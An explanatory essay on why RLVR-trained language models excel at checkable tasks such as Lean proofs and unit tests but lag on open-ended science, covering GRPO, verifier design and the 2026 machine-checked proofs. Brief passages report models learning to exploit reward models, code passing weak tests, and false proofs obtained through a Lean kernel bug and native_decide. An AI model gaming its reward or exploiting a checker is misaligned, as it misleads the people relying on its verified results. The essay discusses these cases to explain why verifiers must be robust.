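# Why language models do better at checkable problems than at open-ended basic science

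## What separates a checkable problem from an open-ended scientific question?

A problem is checkable if a computer program can decide whether a proposed answer is right. Examples include proving a stated theorem and writing code that must pass a fixed set of tests. An open-ended question has no such program, because nobody has settled in advance what form a good answer takes or how to tell success from failure. Much of science consists of such questions. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now learn largely by practising on checkable problems, and by late 2026 they had solved some famous open problems in mathematics. They have done much less well on open-ended research questions, and people who study AI disagree about why and about how long this gap will last.

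### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights, and training adjusts them. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

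In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and technique. But pretraining doesn't check whether a proof is valid or a claim is true, so unless developers filter out flawed proofs, the model is trained to predict them in the same way as correct ones.

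In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the attempt, and that score is the reward. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. If a model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and two reach the right answer, those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. A training algorithm then shifts the weights so that attempts like the successful two become more probable. Nobody has to write out a worked solution, as long as a person or a program can recognise a correct one.

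The source of a model's training score makes a large difference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which outputs people prefer, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier computes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes RLVR as a method for tasks that demand factual correctness, such as mathematics and coding. According to the report, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. So what models become good at now depends a good deal on what a verifier can grade.

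### Two verifiers: Lean and the unit test

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical proof is a piece of code. Here is a complete proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, adapted from Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
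  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The opening line defines a number n as even if n = 2k for some number k. The theorem then states the task of constructing a proof that m + n is even from `hm`, a proof that m is even, and `hn`, a proof that n is even. The last two lines do this by taking a number j with m = 2j and a number k with n = 2k from the assumptions, then using j + k as the number whose double is m + n. The instruction `rw` ("rewrite") shows by substitution that m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Changing `j + k` to `j * k` in the last line produces an error message instead of a proof.

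Lean's verdict on a proof deserves trust because it depends on so little code. According to Lean's reference manual, a small core program called the kernel only checks finished proofs. The software people write to search for proofs can be elaborate and have bugs, but every proof must still pass the kernel's check, whether it came from that software or from a language model.

Lean also separates a theorem's statement from its proof. A tutorial from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024) first states the even-number theorem with the word `sorry` in place of the proof. A person or a model can then try to replace `sorry` with a proof, and Lean can check each attempt.

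Programmers have a humbler tool, the unit test. The documentation for Python's *unittest*, a standard testing library, defines a test case as a check "for a specific response to a particular set of inputs". For a function that should sort a list, one could write:

```python
def test_sort():
    assert my_sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

If `my_sort` returns anything other than 1, 2, 3, the test fails. Unlike the Lean proof, which covers every pair of natural numbers, this test covers only one list, so a useless function that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass it. Programmers therefore write many tests, including ones for empty lists and repeated entries. Both tools are still attractive for training because they can check answers quickly, as often as needed, without a human judge.

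### Simon's distinction

Basic science is research that aims to understand how something works and has no fixed practical target, such as studying how birds find their way when they migrate at night. Developing a battery that must survive 2,000 charges is applied work, and its target also serves as the test. The lack of a practical target does not explain why the bird question is harder to grade than a theorem, because pure mathematics usually has no practical target either, and Lean can grade its proofs.

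Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, offered an account of the difference in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). A problem is well structured, on this account, to the extent that it has some or all of six features:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. One can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between in a single "problem space".
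3. One can represent the moves from state to state there too, including moves that the solver merely considers.
4. The same holds for any knowledge the solver might gain about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the solver's description of what each action does is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

Theorem proving meets the criteria on this list well. A mechanical proof checker supplies the test, as Simon noted decades before Lean existed, and a proof doesn't depend on predictions about the physical world. Designing a house meets few of the criteria. The client specifies a budget and a number of rooms, but these are far from enough to test whether a house is good. Nobody can list the possible designs beforehand, since the architect may think of a geodesic dome or of building in ice. Plans also predict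 the finished building poorly; Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. The bird question is much more like designing a house, because no one can list all the candidate explanations in advance and the effect of an experiment depends on the bird.

After drawing this distinction, Simon spent most of the paper weakening it. Even theorem proving fails the requirement about knowledge, because a hard proof may depend on an analogy or other idea from outside the original problem space. The architect divides the ill-structured job into pieces such as heating, roofing and plumbing. Each piece becomes well structured once the architect recalls what it has to do, so the problem is "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". Simon called the boundary between the two kinds of problem vague and fluid, and thought that problems mostly become well structured when somebody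 prepares them for a solver. He also thought that artificial intelligence would need no fundamentally new mechanism to solve ill-structured problems.

Simon's argument is a good reason not to treat checkable and open-ended problems as entirely separate, but it does less to settle whether RLVR can produce a scientist. Simon was describing how a solver works through a problem, and the architect in his example can fill in the missing requirements from memory built up over years of professional experience. He said little about how a machine would acquire such a memory. Training with a verifier requires a test that exists beforehand and that a computer can run thousands of times, and the architect starts without such a test.

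### Which stages of research can a machine grade?

Simon's point about pieces also applies to research. A scientific project contains many tasks, some of them quite checkable. The table divides the work into six stages and shows the bird question at each one.

| Stage | In the bird study | Can a machine usually grade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that night navigation deserves years of work | No. A literature search can at most show whether someone has already answered it. |
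| Forming hypotheses | Proposing that birds use the stars, or that they sense the Earth's magnetic field | Rarely. A program can test the fit to existing data, but rival hypotheses may fit equally well. |
| Designing a study | Rotating the magnetic field around caged birds, with no stars in view | In part. A program can calculate how many birds the study needs, but not which other causes the design fails to rule out. |
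| Carrying it out | Recording which way the birds try to fly, and running the analysis | Usually, where the work is code or calculation. Laboratory and field work also need instruments and people. |
| Interpreting the result | Deciding whether a change of heading reveals a magnetic sense or a reaction to the equipment | In part. The statistics are checkable; the inference from them mostly is not. |
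| Judging its importance | Deciding whether the finding should change what biologists study next | No, at least not at the time. |

These are tendencies, and they vary by field. Where the whole experiment runs on a computer, as in much AI research, a machine can grade more of the design stage, for instance by measuring how much computation a proposed series of experiments needs to reach a given result. "Research taste", the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret their results, falls mainly in the rows where the answer is "no" or "in part".

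The table also makes research look more orderly than it is. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), stress that researchers have to backtrack and consider unconventional approaches, often without a clear sign of whether they are succeeding. Grading each stage separately would miss the skill of knowing when to abandon a hypothesis and return to an earlier stage. In a separate note, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, predicts that people will be able to hand to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will work in the gaps between tasks, which are hard to formalise. He also makes the point behind the table's last row, that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

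A proof of a famous conjecture is a somewhat special achievement because mathematicians had already chosen the question, stated it precisely and agreed on its importance, sometimes generations earlier. The remaining work was extremely hard, but a proof checker can check the result.

### The claim in two strengths

The claim that current models are poorly suited to basic science has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that models trained with a verifier's rewards cannot do basic science, and that more of the same training will not help, because a verifier can reward too little of what makes science good. The weak form is only that models do worse at basic science than at mathematics and software. It does not specify how large the gap is or whether it is shrinking.

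An AI agent's failure at an open research question today supports the weak form. It is also consistent with the strong form but does not establish it, because a model that is merely behind would fail too. One solid piece of open-ended science by a model trained this way would refute the strong form but not the weak form. Besides using verifiers, developers pretrain models on text that includes many scientific papers, and they use human feedback, which can reward things that no program can check. Showing that models cannot do basic science therefore requires showing that verifiers cannot grade it, that nothing else in the training makes up for this, and that skill learned on checkable tasks does not carry over.

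The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that big conceptual breakthroughs make poor training targets because scientists may take decades or centuries to recognise them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) disagrees, arguing in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that models are only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check work and are improving at it quickly.

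None of them defends the strong form outright. Patel comes closest, arguing from what training can reward, but concludes only that one cannot *easily* train for conceptual breakthroughs. Kapoor and Narayanan qualify their claim with a "yet" in the title of their essay on research agents. Todd, on the other side, agrees that models are worse at some of these tasks but denies that this means slow progress. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the gap is closing, and how fast.

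## How does training against a proof checker or test suite work?

How fast models can improve at open-ended science depends partly on what reinforcement learning needs from a task. The arithmetic of a single training update shows these needs fairly clearly. The algorithm below is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used to train its model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each of the model's attempts at a problem with its other attempts at the same problem.

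### One update, step by step

Suppose the task is to prove a theorem in Lean. The training software runs the model eight times on the same statement. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Lean accepts two attempts, which each get a reward of 1, and rejects the other six, which each get 0.

GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better an attempt did than the group as a whole:

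```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted proof therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If Lean had accepted six of the eight, each accepted proof would have gotten only +0.58 and each rejected one −1.73, so a success has a larger effect on the model when successes are rare.

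The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

```
J = average over attempts of [ min( ρ_i × A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × D ]
```

The ratio ρ_i is the probability the adjusted model gives attempt i, divided by the probability the model gave that attempt when producing it. At the start every ratio is 1. J rises when an accepted proof becomes more probable, because its advantage is positive, or when a rejected one becomes less probable. The function `clip` replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If ε is 0.2, J stops rising once an accepted proof has become 20% more probable, so a single lucky group can't change the model very much. D measures how far the model has drifted from a saved reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

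These settings are a matter of judgment. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports setting β to 0.001 and, in one stage of training, ε to 10, a very loose limit. The paper warns that a lower ε can stop the model from learning from many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

The basic version of GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, here +1.73 if the proof is accepted and −0.58 if it fails. This rewards any detours in an accepted proof and penalises good ideas in an attempt that a later slip spoiled. But useful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, so over many groups the model shifts towards them. Researchers dispute whether this adds new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. The training requires a huge number of attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts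 per question. That comes to about 5.3 million graded attempts, which would take a person about ten years at one a minute, day and night.

### Why the model must sometimes succeed already

If Lean rejects all eight attempts or accepts all eight, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero, so the update contains no information about how to prove the theorem. GRPO can learn from a problem only when the group contains both successes and failures.

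If the model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so more than 99% of groups would be wasted. The table gives the chance of a mixed group for other success rates and group sizes.

| Model's success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
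| 1 in 10 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99 in 100 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

Pretraining enables a model to solve some problems before reinforcement learning begins. The model that became R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, before this training and 77.9% afterwards. A network with random weights would practically never produce a valid proof, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to reward and could not begin to improve it.

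The most direct remedy for hard problems is to make more attempts, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. As the table shows, 64 attempts help a good deal when the success rate is 1 in 100 but much less when it is 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, it takes about 690 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

Developers can also supply easier problems. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into formal language, according to Nature Asia. With so many statements, some are likely to suit the model's current level. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof can generate related variants and train on those before returning to the original, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*. Proving a weaker version adjusts the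 model's weights, which may enable it to prove the full theorem.

Training can also give partial rewards. A program that passes seven of ten tests can earn 0.7 instead of nothing, which distinguishes it from one that passes none. *DeepSeekMath* found that rewarding each step of a mathematical argument worked better than rewarding only the outcome. But a reward model scored the steps, so the extra information was another model's estimate. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek's developers avoided such reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen the models being trained learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

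The attempts must also stay varied. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that mathematical training caused "entropy collapse" in the smallest model, meaning that its probability became concentrated on a narrow range of outputs. The developers responded by alternating between training on mathematics and training on coding.

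In science, too, a model needs some initial success to learn from. A model that never proposed a good explanation of how birds navigate would learn nothing from its grades, even if the grader were perfect.

### What makes a check good for training

Each check has to be fast because training involves grading millions of attempts. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which a language model writes Lean proofs on request. Generating the text takes 86% of the running time and checking it takes 9%, so checking adds little time. If each of R1-Zero's attempts had needed one day in a laboratory, a single laboratory would have taken more than 14,000 years to test them all.

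Lean can be slow. *h1* (2026), which tested a proof-writing system on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, reports that every attempt at problem 125 ran into Lean's time limit. When a verifier runs out of time, it can't distinguish a correct proof that is slow to check from a useless one. Very large proofs also need powerful hardware. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory on a 13-million-line proof, but he succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

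A verifier needs to be accurate, because training makes any bad work it accepts more common and discourages any good work it rejects. It should also give the same verdict every time it checks the same work. Finally, a correct result should be hard to reach by chance. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. About 90% of groups of eight guesses would contain both right and wrong answers, and GRPO would reward the correct guesses even though they were lucky. By contrast, random text has practically no chance of forming a valid proof of a difficult theorem.

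Lean's accuracy comes from its small kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than that of Coq, an older proof checker whose complicated, interacting features had repeatedly led to errors. The approach largely worked, and nobody reported a soundness bug (a flaw that lets a false theorem through) in Lean 3's kernel in its entire release history.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers said they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). According to Lean's release notes, a separately written checker called nanoda did not have the same flaw, which is a good reason to run more than one checker. In *Riemann con leche*,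 Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection for comparing them. He also built one, con-leche, that comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

Another false proof shows why the trusted code should stay small. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch between Lean's definition of an operation on text and the compiled version of that operation. The company used the mismatch to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was sound, but the proof used `native_decide`, a command that makes Lean also trust its compiler, a much larger piece of software. Users can avoid this risk by not using the command. *Maximizing Algebraic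 Connectivity with $2(n-2)$ Edges* (2026), which used an AI agent to produce a formal proof about networks, instead had the kernel repeat every finite calculation.

Unit tests, like Lean, run quickly, but they offer a weaker guarantee. Suppose a bug affects 1% of a program's possible inputs. Fifty randomly chosen tests will all miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If that happens, the faulty program earns full reward, and training reinforces the bug along with the code that works. Rewarding a model for matching the correct final answer, as DeepSeek did for math problems, has a similar weakness, since faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right number.

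Lean can also check programs. In *Eureka*'s trials, the service completed 850 of 866 tasks that required proving properties of code. Such a proof holds for every input that the formal statement covers, but somebody first has to define correct behaviour formally, and no kernel can check whether the statement captures what its author meant. Most software has no such definition, and writing tests is usually much easier.

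### Using the checker to search

A checker remains useful after training, when the weights no longer change, because it can discard failures. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If a model proves a theorem only once in every 1,000 attempts, it can learn almost nothing from a group of eight attempts. But 1,000 attempts will include a valid proof about 63% of the time, and 5,000 attempts will include one over 99% of the time. Lean can check them all automatically and identify the valid proof. Without Lean, a mathematician would have to find it among thousands of attempts that might look equally plausible.

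Software can use a proof checker's feedback to do better than repeated independent attempts. When Lean rejects a proof, it reports the error and its location, which is much more informative than a reward of 0. The *Eureka* service feeds these messages back to the model, which revises its work. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, with no task-specific training, *Eureka* proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university mathematics competition. Across eight sets of tasks, the first recorded run completed 83.4% of the entries, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%. On the olympiad problems, the restarts raised the number solved from 5 to 22 out of 24.

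The method also works on research problems. *Eureka* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine open Erdős problems in 2026. A simple loop that alternated between a model and Lean solved the same nine, though at greater cost on the hardest ones, so the more elaborate search strategy apparently helped mainly by reducing cost.

Long proofs usually require breaking the theorem into smaller claims, called lemmas, and proving each separately. The agent in *Maximizing Algebraic Connectivity* worked through 694 lemmas in eighteen days. It produced about 240,000 lines of Lean, of which the final proof needed just under 30,000. The unused lines did not affect the proof's correctness, because every line that remained had to pass Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. An agent working on a scientific hypothesis has no equivalent check, so a mistaken conclusion early in a project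 can misdirect all the work that follows.

### From AlphaProof to DeepSeek-R1

AlphaProof brought training against Lean to wide attention. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the system in July 2024 and reported that it and a companion system for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, matching a silver medallist's score. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described AlphaProof's method in *Nature* more than a year later.

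The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from Tülu 3, a set of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Its developers rewarded the models for reaching known answers to math problems, without requiring formal proofs, and for following instructions that a program could check, such as how long a reply should be.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and showed that such simple rewards could improve a model's reasoning. The developers trained one model, R1-Zero, without first giving it worked solutions to copy. A program compared its final answers to math problems with the correct ones and ran its code for programming contest problems on test cases. Responses in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew longer, and it more often checked its own work or tried another approach. Its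 scores also rose on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

R1-Zero is early evidence of the gap between checkable and open-ended work. Its developers found it limited at writing and at answering open-ended questions, which they attributed to its narrow, rule-based training. Its responses also mixed languages and were hard to read. To make R1, a leading "reasoning" model in 2025, they supplemented verifiers with examples of good responses and reward models that captured human preferences.

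### The proofs of 2026

The three best-known machine-checked results of 2026 arrived within seven weeks. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture is about satisfying as many constraints as possible. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

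On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The result is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero, remained open in late November.

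On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line and gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

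One day later, the community that maintains Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran many of the checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists an exported proof of about 62 gigabytes, which the proof checker con-leche accepted in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that the search had taken months of repeated work under expert guidance. RLVR depends on this difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it.

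In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computation as a ChatGPT Pro subscriber would use in three hours. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon had to withdraw three papers because of a sign error, and Buzzard notes on Xena that none of the three had come with Lean code.

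### Did Lean train these models?

AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by generating proofs in Lean, with a reward that depended on whether Lean accepted them. But many models reason in ordinary mathematical prose, and somebody, often another AI system, translates the argument into Lean afterwards. In those cases, Lean is used to check the proof but was not used to train the model that found it.

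Two Erdős problems show how one system can find a proof and another can formalise it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose OpenAI model, produced an informal argument that a specialised system called Aristotle used to construct the Lean proof. For problem 1051, an agent that Google DeepMind had built on its Gemini model found the main result on its own in 2025. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how a different system later turned the paper on that result into 8,513 lines of Lean. Aristotle had failed to formalise the same paper after tens of hours, so formalising a proof can itself be hard.

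In August 2026, Claude found a new result about the zeta function and volunteered to write it up as a paper. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and another employee prepared a Lean version. In a separate project, Anthropic had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Its achievement was in translation and construction, since the main ideas were already in print.

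A theorem's formal proof may not match its written proof. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof.

OpenAI's October release mostly fits the pattern of writing proofs in prose first. More than half of its papers had no Lean code, so finding those results cannot have required a finished Lean proof. It is less clear whether the Riemann proof fits, because Alpöge released only the Lean version but said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The public record does not show how far Lean's feedback guided the search.

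Leech and colleagues found that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the company's prompts, and only those ten came with a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not seem to have described how they trained the models behind the October and November proofs in a way comparable to DeepSeek's account of R1. It is therefore unclear how much of the training used Lean, how much used known answers or tests, and how much used human or model judgments.

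*K2-Horizon* is an exception, although its models did not produce these proofs. Its developers trained separate copies of their largest model in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, using a verifier to score the outcome in each area, and then merged the copies. Although they trained one copy specifically for science, they name expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main gap relative to comparable open models. This doesn't show that verifiers caused the gap, since the models also differ in size and pretraining.

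It is still plausible that the models behind the famous proofs became skilled by practising on large numbers of problems that a machine could grade. There is good evidence that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by training with Lean, but much less evidence that general-purpose models did. If those models learned mainly from final answers, as R1-Zero did, then their skill already extends somewhat beyond what the verifier graded, because a proof requires far more than a correct final answer.

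## What does a passed check leave out, even in mathematics and software?

When Lean accepts a proof, it establishes that a particular statement follows from particular definitions. Somebody still has to decide whether the definitions capture the intended idea and whether the statement was worth proving. A small change to the earlier proof about even numbers shows how badly the first of these can go wrong:

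```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, k = 2 * n

theorem even_add_even {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  ⟨2 * (m + n), rfl⟩
```

This version defines n as even when some number k equals 2n, but it should require n to equal 2k. Every number can be doubled, so every number counts as "even", including 3. Lean still accepts the proof, and the theorem has the same name and wording, but it is now about all numbers instead of just the even ones.

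A result can be unimportant even when its definitions are correct and its proof passes the check. Lean would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and a training reward of 1 for each wouldn't reflect the difference in importance.

### The work that comes before a proof

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose problems, invent definitions and build theories that connect results, and sometimes this work is most of the achievement. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". Once he had the preliminaries right, the proof took a few pages, and the preliminaries were even easier. The hard part was apparently finding a setting in which the theorem became easy. A verifier would give the same reward to a long, ugly proof of the theorem, even if that proof explained nothing. Bessis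 opens his essay with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen, a question that casts them as spectators. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who published the essay on his blog, describes its subject as a final stronghold for human mathematicians, deciding which mathematics is interesting. This is partly a claim about who should choose. People could keep that authority even if a model became good at suggesting problems, so the claim isn't by itself evidence that models lack the ability.

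### Gowers on what models are good at

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first construction of a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic structure that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate. Another was about colouring the lines between every pair of points with k colours. With enough points, a single-coloured triangle must appear, and OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially in k.

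In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called these results extraordinarily impressive. He still doubted that models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good, working at their speed, would have produced many more results. So he tried to work out which problems suited them.

He noticed that almost all the most famous solutions up to then were counterexamples, meaning objects that break a proposed rule. He pointed out that models can also prove difficult statements, so they aren't only good at finding counterexamples. He then showed that it's surprisingly hard to say what a counterexample is. The obvious definition is an object that refutes a claim of the form "every object of this type has this property". By that definition, Vinogradov found a counterexample when he proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three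 primes. His theorem shows that there is some N beyond which every odd number is such a sum, and this N refutes the claim that every starting point has an odd number beyond it that is not. Nobody would describe his theorem that way, because the work lay in proving something about all large odd numbers, not in finding N.

Gowers concluded that a useful theory has to identify the interesting part of a statement and explain why models would be well suited to such problems. He did not claim to have a clear-cut classification that fitted the known cases, and he expected his essay to be interesting mainly as a record of early August 2026.

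The pattern he described stopped holding within two months. By Leech and colleagues' count, only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, were counterexamples. Two conjectures proved in November could not have been settled by finding a single object. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which has to rule out every possible misplaced zero. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This conjecture from the 1970s says that no reasonably small combination of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, when the table is large. A proof therefore has to rule out every small combination.

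The 21% figure depends on a classification of the kind that Gowers found slippery, and it describes only the successes. We don't know how many of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model had counterexamples to find, so we can't tell whether the model was better at those. But the cruder idea that models do well *only* at counterexamples no longer holds. And 372 results in a day looks a lot like a flood, so the argument from the lack of one no longer holds either.

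These were nevertheless solutions to problems people had already posed. Some of the proofs contain inventions, such as the new construction Moshkovitz noted in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. So models can devise new objects to reach a goal they've been given, but it's less clear that they can choose the goal.

### First Proof

Famous conjectures are an unusual sample of mathematics. Researchers more often need to prove a lemma on the way to a larger result, and the First Proof project tests AI systems on problems of that kind. The first round consisted of ten questions that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took from their own research and published in *First Proof*. They kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Two more rounds have followed, each with ten new problems.

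| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Anyone, for a week | Four publicly available systems | Five systems, with 24 hours each |
| Who graded | No official graders | At least two expert referees per answer, who did not know which system wrote it | Two or three expert referees per answer, also blind |
| What counted as solved | No fixed standard | Flawless, or needing only minor revisions | An average of at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
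| Best result | 2 of 10 in the organisers' own tests | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the February round as an experiment in which the organisers enforced no rules. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' tests, models confidently presented proofs of all ten statements. Only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. OpenAI believed six of its ten answers were probably right, but its models had received feedback from human mathematicians. Others soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

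In June the organisers admitted only public models, and they paid experts to grade the answers. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) lists four grades, much like a journal's, from essentially flawless to rejected. The uncertainty about the top score came from answers on the border between minor and major revisions, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Some of the successes came from stamina, as when one system carried through an approach that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious.

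*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, describes Johannes Schmitt's preliminary analysis of the failures in June. Schmitt, whose team built the winning system, reports that on some problems the models missed a clever idea that the human solution needed, and on others they had the right approach but couldn't complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, but were further from the published literature.

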